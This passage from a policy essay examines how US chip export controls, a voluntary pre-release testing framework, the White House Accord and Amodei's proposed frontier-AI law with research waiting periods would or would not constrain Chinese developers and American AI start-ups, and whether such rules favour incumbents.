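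The United States has used this control mainly against China. Its export rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia and use them over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

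Chinese factories can't easily make up the loss. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to foreign computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose a start-up builds on Kimi, each new Kimi is 95 days behind the frontier on release, as K3 was, and nobody else publishes anything better. With a release every six months, the start-up would be about six months behind on average. With one release a year,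 it would be about nine months behind on average, and just over 15 months behind just before the next release. The slowdown is only a forecast, and the rule is too new to have shown its effect.

Chip controls do much less to limit post-training or everyday use. The 64 H100s in the earlier example need about 0.16 megawatts, and thousands of organisations have that many chips. One of GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits cost $1,000, which would rent a server with eight H100s for less than two days. Chinese chips can also run finished models. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. So the controls can delay the next large model, but they can't take back a published one or stop people from adapting it.

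A company could try to hide a large run by spreading it over many small sites. Publicly documented runs of this kind have been much smaller than frontier runs. In late 2024 Prime Intellect, the start-up whose engineers later helped Arcee, trained the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 on a trillion tokens, using chips on three continents. By the usual approximation, that took 6 × 10²² operations, or about 1/1,700 of the American threshold. Developers have had two years to improve the technique, but coordinating tens of thousands of chips across distant sites over the internet is still slow.

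None of these rules limits an American start-up that rents American chips. To cover such start-ups, Congress could require cloud companies to report any customer that orders enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations, then make the customer show that it follows the same rules as the leading companies. This would be easier to enforce while the chip shortage lasts, because a start-up refused by one supplier would struggle to find another. Amodei has instead asked Congress for three chip-control bills, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. These might slow a Chinese newcomer but wouldn't affect an American one.

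### Testing before release and the White House Accord

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks* reports that officials completed the framework in August. A start-up can decline to take part. In November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), officials would not disclose how the framework worked, which would have made it hard for a newcomer to prepare for the tests.

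The government can also act without a company's consent. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts. The department used export controls, which have no revenue test, so it could presumably do the same to a start-up. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims one.

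An order to cut off access to a model works only if the developer runs the model on its own machines. Nobody can cut off access to weights that are already on other people's computers. The US government could forbid American companies to use a particular Chinese model, but people elsewhere would keep using it, and a start-up could train the model further and disguise its origin.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. The signatories therefore agreed to take care but not to slow down, and companies that haven't signed have no obligations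 under the Accord.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force. Nvidia's participation in the White House meeting with the developers may be more useful than another developer's signature. If the government made the Accord's safeguards a condition of buying chips in bulk, it could reach a company that had not attended the meeting.

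### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei's November proposal would go well beyond any of these. Under its main provisions, which Lifland quotes, companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they started training it or using it internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check the companies' safety practices. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

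The waiting period is the part aimed most directly at pace. For 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Lifland estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He favours a longer wait and limits on how much computing power companies can use for AI research.

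Anthropic's own wait of 14 days is between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to investor pressure to keep up with rivals. The company had sold shares to the public only weeks earlier. A newcomer that objects to waiting is unlikely to wait at all without a law, since even a company that favours waiting does so little of it voluntarily.

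Whether the law would apply to such a newcomer depends on how it defines a frontier company. The clearest indication is Anthropic's June framework, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The start-up with the $300 million run would exceed the compute threshold but neither financial threshold, so it would be exempt. A secretive company with no customers would be covered only once its AI research and development spending passed $1 billion a year.

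That spending limit looks too high for a law meant to slow the frontier, because a well-funded company might come close to the frontier before spending that much. A limit of $200 million would cover the imaginary start-up and still exempt Arcee, which spent $20 million on its Trinity models.

An October draft of Anthropic's bill would let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. California uses the same figures in its definition of catastrophic risk. This power might stop a dangerous start-up, but it would not slow one whose model passed the tests.

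Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law. Liability has no compute threshold, so it could reach both hypothetical start-ups. But a company with $10 million in the bank can't pay for $1 billion in damage, and its investors lose only what they put in. The threat of a lawsuit therefore restrains a small company less than a large one, unless the law also requires insurance.

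No American statute can make a Chinese developer wait 90 days before using its own model for research. Amodei relies on chip controls and an agreement with China for that.

### Whether such rules protect the incumbents

Sacks again accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in August, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei's answer is to exempt small companies. He points to the $500 million revenue test in California and New York, according to Lawfare. Lawfare adds that start-ups dispute how well such exemptions protect them.

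Amodei has the better case on California's law. The start-up that trains from scratch would have to publish a short report and tell the state about serious accidents. Even if it hired three people to handle this for a total of $1 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of the cost of its training run. The start-up that adapts Inkling would have no duties under the law.

The objection is stronger against the proposed federal law. A start-up that has raised $1 billion to train one model pays for its staff and chips while it waits for government tests, and it has no older products to bring in money. If the tests took three months and the start-up spent $30 million a month, the wait would cost it $90 million. Anthropic, by contrast, could postpone its next training run by six weeks and go on selling its existing models. A government could reduce the start-up's costs by setting a deadline for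 its tests and paying for them itself.

Exempting the start-up would avoid the cost, but it would also let a company that might soon reach the frontier go as fast as it liked. Lawmakers could instead exempt companies with little revenue from routine paperwork, while applying tests and waiting periods to any company whose model came close enough to the frontier. A start-up with a weak model would then have little to do, but one with a model as capable as Anthropic's would have to wait as long as Anthropic, even if it had no revenue.
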